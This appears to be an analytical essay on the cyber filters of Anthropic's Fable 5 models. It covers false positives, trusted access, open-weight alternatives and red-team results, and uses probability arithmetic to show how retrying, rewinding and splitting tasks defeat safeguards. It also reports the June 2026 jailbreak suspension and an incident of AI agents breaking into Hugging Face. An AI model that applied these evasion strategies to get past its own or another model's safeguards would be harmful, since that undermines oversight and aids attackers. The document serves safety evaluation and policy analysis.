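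The new permission accounts for part of the 60% drop in false positives that Anthropic claims for Fable 5.1. The filter still sends penetration testing, exploit writing and binary scanning to Opus models. According to Anthropic, it also triggers less often on secure coding, patching of known flaws and incident response, which it was always supposed to allow. Those changes correct errors, so they should not reduce safety much.

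Anthropic nevertheless gave Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin than Opus 5, because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking. If this pattern continues, the filter will interrupt more harmless work with each more capable model unless its accuracy improves.

### The cost to defenders

Security staff had serious grounds for complaint. A defender responding to a break-in may need the best available model immediately, and a handover partway through can leave a weaker model to continue a difficult analysis.

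The safeguards also intervened outside security work, in tests of computer use and office work. Anthropic tested Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with their normal safeguards on OSWorld 2.0, which measures how well a model operates a computer, and gave a score of zero on any task in which the safeguards intervened. It did the same for Fable 5 on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, where Fable 5 scored 17.1%, compared with 26.9% for Opus 5 and 31.4% for Fable 5.1. Anthropic acknowledges that interventions probably lowered the scores, but it doesn't say by how much or which filter was responsible, so the gap may have other causes too.

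Anthropic has not disputed the main complaint. It told Axios in June that it was being more conservative at first and was working to improve the safeguards over time. Later updates have improved them for programmers and for people who fix flaws in their own code. The updates help penetration testers and others who write exploits professionally much less, because Anthropic blocks that work on purpose, and a more accurate filter would block it more reliably.

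### Trusted access

Anthropic offers these users trusted access, which means it checks who they are and then gives them a version with fewer safeguards. The check supplies information that the text of a request lacks, which changes p in the formula above. If 2% of exploit-writing requests from the general public are harmful and the threshold is 1%, the filter should block them, but if only 0.01% of the same requests from verified security firms are harmful, it should allow them.

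Verified users have often had to use a weaker model. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic recommended that people with dual-use work apply to its Cyber Verification Program and use Opus 4.8, while Mythos 5 was open only to a small group of partners. In September, Anthropic changed its recommendation to Opus 5. It plans to add Mythos-class models to the programme "in the near future", but for now it offers Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations.

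Vetting suits established companies, which can prove what they do, better than independent researchers who look for flaws in their spare time. It also concentrates risk in the approved accounts, because someone who steals one, or an insider who abuses one, faces a weaker filter than the public does.

Anthropic offers a more restricted alternative called Claude Security, which scans a company's code for vulnerabilities and proposes repairs for a person to review. It runs on Mythos 5.1 and is available to all customers of Claude Enterprise, Anthropic's service for large organisations. Customers can use the stronger model to find flaws without having direct access to it. This helps companies repair their own software, but it doesn't help testers who must prove that a flaw can be exploited.

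## What a blocked attacker can still do

A blocked attacker can switch to the fallback model, another company's model, a model with no filter, or ordinary hacking tools. Blocking a request therefore removes only the advantage Fable 5 has over the best of those alternatives. In the remaining-harm model, w is the share of the harm that a blocked attacker still achieves, so blocking an attack prevents 1 − w of its harm. If a free model let an attacker do 90% as much damage, even a perfect filter on Fable 5 would prevent only 10% of the harm.

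### Mythos 5 and the fallback model on the same tests

The alternative closest to hand is the fallback model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic compared it with Mythos 5 on four tests of hacking ability.

ExploitBench divides building an exploit into 16 milestones. The early ones include reaching the faulty code and crashing the program. The last is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any instructions on the target. OSS-Fuzz has a grade between a simple crash and full control for a "write primitive", the ability to change the program's memory. CyberGym allows one try at each flaw. In the Firefox 147 test, an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found the crashes. A full exploit in that test has to read and copy a secret.

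The last column of the table divides Opus 4.8's score by that of Mythos 5.

| Test | What the score counts | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Milestones reached on 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine | 78% | 40% | 0.51 |
| OSS-Fuzz | Programs in which the model caused at least a crash | 80.0% | 61.5% | 0.77 |
| OSS-Fuzz | Programs in which it gained at least a write primitive | 32.4% | 18.2% | 0.56 |
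| CyberGym | Known flaws reproduced, out of 1,507 | 83.8% | 78.1% | 0.93 |
| Firefox 147 | Full working exploits in 250 trials | 88.4% | 8.8% | 0.10 |

In the Firefox row, Mythos 5 built a full working exploit in 88.4% of trials (221) and Opus 4.8 in 8.8% (22). Opus 4.8 often took control of a processor register, which is about halfway to a full exploit, but it rarely got further. The test leaves out the browser's process sandbox, a barrier that confines hostile code, so none of these exploits would have been enough to take over a Firefox user's computer.

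Opus 4.8 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at reproducing flaws but far worse at exploiting them. OSS-Fuzz shows the same pattern within a single test. The ratio of Opus 4.8's result to Mythos 5's falls from 0.77 for a crash to 0.56 for a write primitive. At the top grade, Mythos 5 took full control in 13 cases and Opus 4.8 in none. Switching to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would not have helped a blocked attacker much, since it scored 34% on ExploitBench.

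An attacker can also narrow the gap by trying more than once. If each attempt at the Firefox task with Opus 4.8 had an independent 8.8% chance of success, 24 attempts would give about the same chance of success as one attempt with Mythos 5. In practice, the attacker would probably need more than 24, because whatever makes one attempt fail will often make the next one fail too.

Anthropic switched off all safeguards for the ExploitBench runs, but Opus 4.8 normally has its own cyber safeguards. Someone redirected from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 would do worse than the table suggests unless they also got past those safeguards. The 57% success rate of Anthropic's automated attacker indicates that Opus 4.8's safeguards are much weaker than Fable 5's.

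### Models with no filter

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. Users can strip out its safeguards, and the developer can't watch what they do with it or take it back.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two leading Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with closed models. It concluded that the two performed like frontier models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

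AISI matched each open model to the closed model with the closest scores and counted the months between their releases. It used 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Opus 4.6, released in February. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI then ran both open models on "The Last Ones", its simulated company network, where GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse there than the headline range implies, falling below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier.

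The open models were also cheaper to run. A full-length run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Safeguards barely hindered the testing. V4-Pro refused a few tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune its setup to them, and it regards the network results as weaker evidence than those from the short tasks.

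A lag in months doesn't measure the gap in ability. Closed models made one of their largest jumps in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and AISI cautioned that its results could not predict whether open models would repeat it. When Fable 5 launched in June, an attacker using GLM-5.2 had roughly the abilities of the best closed models from February, before the jump. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 rivalled Opus 4.8 as an agent at about half the running cost. But CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found it less capable than Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. The fallback, Opus 4.8, was therefore the stronger tool at launch, but nobody could monitor the use of GLM-5.2.

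### Updates since July

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3 in mid-July. The British and American institutes tested it together, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with GLM-5.2 and with the most cyber-capable US models, whose safeguards the testers had disabled.

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
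| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| V8 flaws exploited as far as arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached on "The Last Ones", out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 finished the network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not prevent the attempts. Its ExploitBench score was below the 40% that Anthropic reported for Opus 4.8, although the two sets of tests may not be strictly comparable. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports the first verified solve by an open-weight model that the company had seen on CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on it. Irregular thinks open models now lack reliability over long operations more than they lack knowledge of hacking.

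The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that filters may have held Kimi K3 back. A US official had accused Moonshot AI of training the model on Fable 5's answers, and such training data would contain few answers about exploits because the filter blocks them. If so, the filter slows competing developers as well as individual attackers. The evidence is thin, however, and there was little time to train on Fable 5's answers, since Kimi K3 came out only five weeks after Fable 5, which was offline for part of that time.

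Z.ai trained the next model, GLM-5.3, to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), so it did not need anyone else's exploits to learn from. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, slightly above Mythos 5. Z.ai announced it on 14 August but withheld the weights for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company then released them under a permissive licence.

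*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, and concluded that models as capable as Mythos Preview had reached the public without meaningful safeguards. In the paper's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and has an interest in showing that its own safeguards matter.

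Epoch AI's figures on the lag are less dramatic, but they support the finding about exploits. Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models from six or seven months earlier. Counted back from August, that means January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. But Lee (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 built working one-click exploits for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each. A model can be months behind on an index that combines many tests and still be good enough at the one skill an attacker needs.

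The most advanced closed models have also improved. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models, with safeguards disabled, broke into a hardened network with no deliberately planted route in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A typical run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), which also cautions that nobody was defending the network and that a router error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

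A commercial test found a much smaller gap. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, from a Russian technology site, reports that an open DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks in two simulated networks built by the company Vals, compared with 81% for OpenAI's Daybreak model, which only trusted partners can use.

The filter on a model is therefore most useful on release day and becomes less useful as open-weight models catch up. Fable 5 is about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, which dates from April, so with a lag of four to seven months, an open-weight model would match it between August and November. GLM-5.3 did so at the early end of that window, if Anthropic's assessment of it is right. A filter on a newer, stronger model is more useful again because open-weight models are further behind it.

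### Whether a delay is worth having

A filter that only delays attackers by some months may still do a lot of good if defenders use the time. AISI calls the lag between closed and open models "preparation time". Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders first, and that they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. GLM-5.3's users can't exploit the flaws that were fixed before its release on an up-to-date machine. Fable 5's filter extends the same head start to a model that anyone can use.

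The head start is worth more if fixes reach users quickly. The Firefox exploits in Lee's study came from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users in an update. In that interval, a fix can show an attacker where the vulnerability is. The deputy technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre now advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Many devices will never meet that standard, and a few months' delay does little for owners who seldom patch. A commentator in SecureWorld's *Alert* expects cheap open-weight tools to do the most damage to seldom-patched equipment such as old security cameras and door controls.

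The delay also holds back defenders. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai used this argument for its own release, saying that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced tools too, not just the few organisations with access to Mythos. Hugging Face, an AI platform, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into it in July. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes the disagreement that followed. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic of open release, calls that overstated because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

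Both sides have a point, but the case for a strict filter weakens as open models catch up with Fable 5. While the gap is wide, the filter denies attackers something they can't get elsewhere, and trusted access can give the most important defenders the full model. Once an open model is nearly as good, attackers use that instead, so the filter delays few of them while still interrupting defenders who use Fable 5. A strict filter is therefore easiest to justify in the first months after a release, provided the developer loosens it as the alternatives improve.

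### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Anthropic's July rule, which allowed Fable 5 to find only flaws that other models could also find, partly follows this logic. Anthropic illustrates the principle with Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. In its example, a jailbreak that led a model to the flaw at that time would have been serious because no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero on Anthropic's severity scale today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

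Most flaws may fall into the permitted group, though the share is debatable. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that researchers can already find many of the same bugs as Mythos without using such a model. The security firm Aisle claimed that its system outperformed Mythos in several tests.

Anthropic believes that finding flaws helps defenders more than attackers. As support, it cites the security community, which has long considered responsible disclosure a net benefit, and the US government, which holds that responsibly disclosing a new vulnerability is in the national interest in the vast majority of cases.

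That supports disclosing flaws, but an attacker who finds one with Fable 5 will not disclose it. Whether open access to flaw-finding helps on balance depends on who looks first and how quickly they act. A company that scans its code before release can remove flaws that an attacker would have found with the same tool. But a volunteer who maintains a library in their spare time may not scan it until months after an attacker does.

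In June, the test results were good evidence for Anthropic's rule against writing exploits. The crashes in the Firefox test came from Opus 4.6, an older model, and even Opus 4.8 could seldom exploit them. Exploitation was the scarce skill, so refusing to help with it still prevented most of the harm, even when an attacker already knew of a flaw.

GLM-5.3 weakens that defence because an attacker can now use different models for different steps. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for flaws in source code, and an open-weight model with no working filter can then attempt the exploit. Lee's exploits started from published fixes, which point to the flaw, and a bug report from Fable 5.1 might do the same. Nobody has shown how often this would work against well-defended software. If it works often, the rule against exploits protects much less than it did in June, and the decision to allow searching for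 flaws matters more than the decision to block exploits.

### A range for w

The four tests concentrate on difficult software targets, but most cybercrime doesn't need a new browser exploit. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe argues that no single task holds most criminals back. He expects them to gain more from a private AI agent that helps with every stage of a break-in. For its own safeguard tests, Anthropic chose tasks that models at the level of Opus 4.6 could usually complete, including writing ransomware and compromising a target system. GLM-5.2 performs about as well as Opus 4.6 on AISI's short tasks, so a blocked attacker could probably use it for much of this work.

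A rough estimate of w uses 0.1 for building new exploits, from the Firefox test, and 0.9 for everything else, close to the CyberGym ratio. If new exploits accounted for three-quarters of the harm that attackers would do with an unfiltered Fable 5, w would be 0.3, and if they accounted for one-quarter, 0.7. A range of 0.3 to 0.7 is defensible for June 2026, which means that blocking an attack prevented between 30% and 70% of the harm it would have done.

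After the release of GLM-5.3, the value for exploits has to be higher. Raising it to 0.5, which is a guess, gives a range of 0.6 to 0.8, so blocking an attack prevents only 20% to 40% of the harm.

Both ranges are weakly supported, because they assume the proportions of harm and rely on test success rates, which are a poor measure of damage. The model also works alone in the tests, while a real attacker can steer it, retry and combine tools, which raises w. The difficulty of switching lowers w, since GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters and running it takes expensive hardware or a rented server, so some people would give up. w also varies between attackers, which an average hides. For an attacker who needs a new exploit against a well-defended target, it may still be close to 0.1, and that attacker may do more harm than hundreds of others.

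## Repeated attempts to get past the filter

Many harmful requests in ordinary traffic probably come from people who barely hide what they want and give up when blocked. A determined attacker can change the request and resend it many times, learns a little from each failure, and needs only one attempt to work. A catch rate measured on ordinary traffic is therefore higher than b in the remaining-harm model, where b is the share of determined attackers the filter stops.

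### The arithmetic of trying again

If every attempt has the same chance p of getting past the filter, and no attempt affects another, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The table works this out for a filter that misses 5% of attempts and for one that misses 0.5%.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success, p = 5% | Chance of at least one success, p = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
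| 1 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 14% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 4.9% |
| 50 | 92% | 22% |

A filter that stops 95% of attempts has a 92% chance of letting at least one through if someone tries 50 times. If the developer closes the account after 10 blocks, the attacker's chance of getting through falls to 40%, and after 3 blocks to 14%. With a limit of three, the attacker would need seven accounts on average, so the limit's effectiveness depends on how well the developer can recognise a returning user. Some innocent users would also lose their accounts. Someone who runs 20 harmless sessions a month, each with a 5% chance of being blocked by mistake, has a 7.5% chance of reaching three blocks in that month.

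Even a developer who labelled every attempt correctly could miss that attackers were getting past the filter by retrying. If all attackers keep trying until they succeed, each needs 20 attempts on average, and the filter blocks 19 of those attempts. Every attacker would get in, but the developer would measure a catch rate of 95%.

In the remaining-harm model, with the earlier values of 0.1 for w and 0.2 for d, a filter that blocks 95% of attacks leaves a remaining harm of 0.135. If every attacker makes ten independent attempts, b falls to 0.6 and the remaining harm rises to 0.38. With 50 attempts, the remaining harm is 0.75.

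### Why real attempts are not independent

These figures can be too high, because whatever makes one attempt fail often makes the next one fail too. If the filter always recognises half of the tasks attackers want done, and misses 10% of attempts at the other half, the average success rate on a first attempt is still 5%. But an attacker who tries 50 times has only about a 50% chance of succeeding, because half of the attackers never succeed.

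These estimates can also be too low, because attackers learn from blocked attempts. If the chance of success starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point after each block, an attacker has a 43% chance of succeeding within ten attempts, compared with 10% without learning. Fable 5 makes this learning easier because it notifies users of a block, so an attacker knows which version of a request failed. Hiding the block would remove that signal, but it would also mislead honest users.

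Attempts are least independent after one succeeds. An attacker who has found a wording that works can reuse or share it, and everyone who has it then has a much higher chance of success than the original few percent until the developer fixes the gap.

Many attacks also need a series of requests to get past the filter. OpenAI relies on this for its GPT-5.6 models, and argues that if an attacker completes one step towards severe harm, the safeguards will still stop a later one. This gives much less protection if the attacker can return to the point just before each block and try that step again. If each of ten steps has a 50% chance of getting past the filter, a single run gets through all ten about once in 1,000 times, but an attacker who can retry each blocked step needs only about 20 tries in total. A filter that checks the whole conversation makes the later steps harder, but being able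 to go back still helps an attacker a great deal, and tests that don't allow it will make a filter look stronger than it is.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by how much they unlock. A minor jailbreak gets an answer to a request that the filter blocked only as a precaution. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific harmful behaviour. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviours. Anthropic's launch post defines it as any prompt, script or harness (the software that runs the model and feeds it requests) that lets someone use the model as if it had no safeguards.

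Universal jailbreaks matter more than narrow ones because an attacker can develop one and reuse it across tasks. If a narrow jailbreak takes 40 hours of work and covers one task, 100 tasks take 4,000 hours. A universal jailbreak that takes 400 hours to develop averages 4 hours per task over the same 100 tasks, and people who receive a copy spend almost no time on it.

### Tests before the launch

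Anthropic built its safeguard tests from tasks that older Claude models could do, so that failure to complete a task would reflect the safeguards and not a lack of ability. Anthropic reports in the system card that several testers attacked a version of Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's.

| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | Completed 5% of tasks |
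| Public bug bounty | Modified Opus 4.8 | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two narrow jailbreaks |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| AISI | Fable 5's final safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then parts of longer attacks |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly modified Opus 4.8 | Five days adapting one attack, about five days on another method | A Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks |
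| 10a Labs | Safeguards similar to Fable 5's | About 20 hours | No success on a ransomware task |

None of these testers found a universal jailbreak for long tasks.

The automated attacker was a version of Opus 4.7 that Anthropic had trained to be helpful without the usual refusals. In each run it tried to direct the target model through one short task, and it could rewind or restart when the filter blocked it, which let it break the task into smaller pieces. Its 5% success rate is the share of tasks it completed after many tries, so using it as the chance per attempt in the formula above would count the repetition twice. If the 400 turns had been independent attempts, a 5% success rate would mean a chance of about 0.013% per turn. More likely, a few tasks were easy to get through and the rest were nearly impossible. Some tasks were no harder than encrypting files on a remote server, and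 Anthropic says it had not yet seen a jailbreak succeed on more complex and realistic ones.

This is the most useful of Anthropic's own tests because the attacker could retry, rewind and split up the work, as a real one could. But the result depends on the attacker's ability, and a newer model, or a skilled person working with one, might complete more of the tasks.

Gray Swan, a company that runs competitions for breaking AI systems, organised the bug bounty with Anthropic. Both successes in the public part were on simpler tasks with more legitimate uses, and each needed an approach tailored to that one task. Two successes in 100,000 attempts is a rate of 0.002%, but the attempts were far from independent. They averaged about 36 seconds each, so many must have been small variations on one another. Hours are a better measure of the effort, and participants spent roughly 500 for each narrow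 jailbreak.

The bounty also had weaknesses, which Anthropic lists. Participants had no API access, so they couldn't run highly automated attacks, and they couldn't rewind a conversation after a block. Nearly all the attempts were on the modified Opus 4.8. The private competition on Fable 5 was short and open only to people Anthropic had verified. It was so hard that Anthropic continued it as paid hourly work to keep participants interested. The launch post's figure of over 1,000 hours therefore describes mostly manual attacks on the modified Opus 4.8, a model closely related to Fable 5.

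Trajectory Labs got further with a custom harness and repeated attempts. It had developed its attack on an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to make it work on the launch version. It then used the modified Opus 4.8 to exploit a vulnerability in Firefox, which is the kind of work the filter is supposed to stop. Its jailbreaks for several simpler tasks didn't work on other tasks. But anyone who repeated the Firefox attack on Fable 5 would have a model that is much better at writing exploits.

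### What the UK institute found

AISI's results are the most worrying of the pre-launch tests. Its staff used manual and automated methods, with help from cybersecurity experts, and within a few hours had a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they had extended it to agent work, where it sometimes got the model to carry out several malicious steps in a row. They could not reliably get the model to complete a long task, but they were changing the attack in ways that might make this possible, and they were still testing when Anthropic released the model.

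Another of Anthropic's testers, the unnamed partner whose single harmful requests Fable 5 never answered, tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and none worked. The two results are consistent if the filter is good at recognising attacks that Anthropic could train it on but weaker against new ones. An amateur who copies a method from the internet would then fail, while an expert would need hours to get single answers and days to get parts of an attack.

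The institute had bypassed GPT-5.5's safeguards more completely. The Decoder reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's model. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber query that OpenAI had supplied, including those in which the model acted as an agent over several turns. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

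AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours and had only partly broken Fable 5's after two days. It warns that these times do not measure the safeguards' relative strength and are not comparable with its other tests, because it had little time with Fable 5 and had to adapt its methods to long agent tasks.

More encouragingly, AISI found that the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over several generations of models, according to Computer Weekly's summary of its report on trends in advanced AI. But AISI still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. Hours of expert work will put off casual users, but a criminal group that expects to make money from an attack can easily spend that long.

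OpenAI has responded by searching for weaknesses automatically and on a large scale. It used more than 700,000 GPU hours, or about 80 years on a single chip, to look for universal jailbreaks of the GPT-5.6 models, and it plans to continue for as long as the models are in use. This figure measures how hard OpenAI looked. A developer that finds a jailbreak this way can fix it before anyone else finds it, but the search can only cover the kinds of attack its software can produce.

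### An automated test of Fable 5.1

Fable 5.1 appears in an independent study by the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I). In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) used open-weight models without safeguards to attack three Claude models with 7,826 harmful requests. The comparison covers two attack methods, one that revises its prompts in response to the target's replies and one that makes a single attempt at persuasion. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the reply as harmful.

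| | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, all requests | 2.72% | 5.76% | 8.19% |
| Success rate, cyber requests only | 0.28% | 9.24% | 1.17% |
| Attempts that drew any reply | 56.1% | 91.0% | 76.4% |

Most of the requests in the top row, where Fable 5.1 seems three times as easy to jailbreak as Fable 5, have nothing to do with hacking. They cover ten areas, including hate speech, fraud and medical advice, that the cyber filter is not meant to block. On cyber requests alone, the attacks succeeded 4 times on Fable 5, 17 times on Fable 5.1 and 134 times on Opus 4.8, out of about 1,450 attempts on each. They succeeded far less often on both Fable models than on Opus 4.8, as one would expect if the Fable models' stricter filters were working.

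The gap between the two Fable models is harder to interpret. Franco's attacks on Fable 5.1 came months later and used a newer attacker model, which could explain some of the extra successes. Franco also counts an empty reply as a failed attack, and Fable 5 gave many more empty replies than Fable 5.1. These may be requests the filter blocked, since the API returns a refusal by default, but Franco does not discuss the fallback, which sends flagged requests to an Opus model. If the service Franco used to reach the models had this fallback on, some of the harmful answers may have come from the Opus model. Franco notes that the study does not model production safeguards such as output filters, so it is weak evidence about Anthropic's full system.

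In the study, about half of the revising method's successes against each Fable model came in the first of three rounds, and far fewer came in the third. If the rounds had been independent, with the same low chance of success in each, they would have contributed about a third each. This attacker, at least, gained much less from repeated attempts than the simple formula predicts. Fixed disguises, which don't change in response to the model, succeeded in only 0.04% of almost 47,000 attempts on Fable 5 and 0.17% on Opus 4.8.

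### The suspension in June 2026

Fable 5 went offline because of a jailbreak three days after its public release. Researchers at Amazon had written a report on a way to prompt the model past its safeguards and get it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also produced code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The US government learned of the report and imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June.

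Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same day, says the order barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to the statement, the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials had described the evidence only verbally.

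Officials apparently saw the controls as the fastest way to limit misuse while Anthropic dealt with the problem. Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims* quotes White House adviser David Sacks, who hoped Anthropic would fix the flaw and the model would then return to general release.

Anthropic complied but objected. It argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard to all developers would stop nearly every new release. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

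Anthropic's main defence was that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new and only gave access to routine defensive work. In its tests, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 was reported to have found. All eight models it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest, could reproduce the exploit demonstration.

Critics could fairly reply that Anthropic was evaluating itself. It chose the comparison models, ran the tests and decided what counted as harmful while its most important product was off the market. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) that Fable 5 was supposed to be the safe version of Mythos Preview and that people had got around the restriction within days.

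Anthropic's reading had some support from Katie Moussouris, an outside expert the company had picked to review Amazon's report. Moussouris founded the firm Luta Security and is a former government adviser on cybersecurity. According to Fortune (2026), she found that the jailbreak was easy to perform but that Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using it. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the report contained (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

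Outsiders can also check the comparison with other models, because most of the models Anthropic named are publicly available. If the comparison is right, the episode is weak evidence of how much harm gets past the filter. It does show that thousands of hours of testing had not prevented an easy bypass from turning up within days. A tester looking for dramatic attacks may well overlook a request that resembles ordinary work.

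Anthropic spent the next two weeks working with the government and Amazon and trained a new filter. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and Anthropic says that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The extra false alarms in routine coding were hard to avoid because the jailbreak worked by resembling such tasks, so a stricter filter will also stop more people who are fixing their software.

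The 99% figure is for one technique that Anthropic already knew about and had trained the filter to catch, so it can't be used to estimate how well the filter will work against a new technique. Even with the known technique, if the filter misses 1% of attempts, an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has about a 39% chance of getting past it at least once.

CAISI, the US standards centre, tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic, the company under review, reports that CAISI's researchers agreed the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", but does not give the number of attempts or hours behind that judgement. The government acted on the result. On 26 June it approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, and by 30 June it had lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The Miami Herald reports that CAISI had approved the new safeguards before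 the controls were lifted, and quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

CAISI's approval is better evidence than Anthropic's own assessment because the centre is part of the government that ordered the suspension and had no obvious reason to favour the company. But the approval also covers the old safeguards, which Amazon's researchers had bypassed, so CAISI evidently did not regard an easy jailbreak of this kind as proof that a filter is weak.

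### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

The government and Anthropic had disagreed about whether the jailbreak justified a recall, which Anthropic blamed partly on the lack of a common standard. Anthropic began drafting a scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published an early version in July. It proposes scoring each jailbreak on four axes.

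| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | Produces expert-level work, or makes experts much faster |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or the finder keeps it confidential | Already public, or very easy to find |

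The first two axes describe what an attacker gains, and the others describe how soon the jailbreak could cause trouble. The sum of the scores gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) through CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium) and CJS-3 (high) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

The sum sets a minimum level, but Anthropic may choose a higher one, for example if a narrow jailbreak reveals a critical flaw in widely used software, if there is no quick fix, or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with others. For the most severe cases, such as a jailbreak that criminals are already using to cripple a power grid, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity. It has also set up a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit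 jailbreaks of Fable 5.

Capability gain matters most, because a score of zero there ends the assessment at CJS-0. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon jailbreak would get that rating even though it was easy to use and soon widely known. This is reasonable if the aim is to measure added harm, but it makes the result depend heavily on who measures the gain and which tools they compare it with. Critics could distrust Anthropic on this point in June.

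Adding up the scores can also underrate a dangerous jailbreak. A universal jailbreak that a foreign intelligence service developed over months and kept secret would score low on discoverability, and perhaps on ease of use, yet it could do more damage than a well-known trick that anyone can copy. Anthropic can raise the score to correct for this, but only if it knows the jailbreak exists. The discoverability score can also change suddenly, because a confidential finding scores zero until somebody leaks it and then gets the full score.

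### Making attacks slow and expensive

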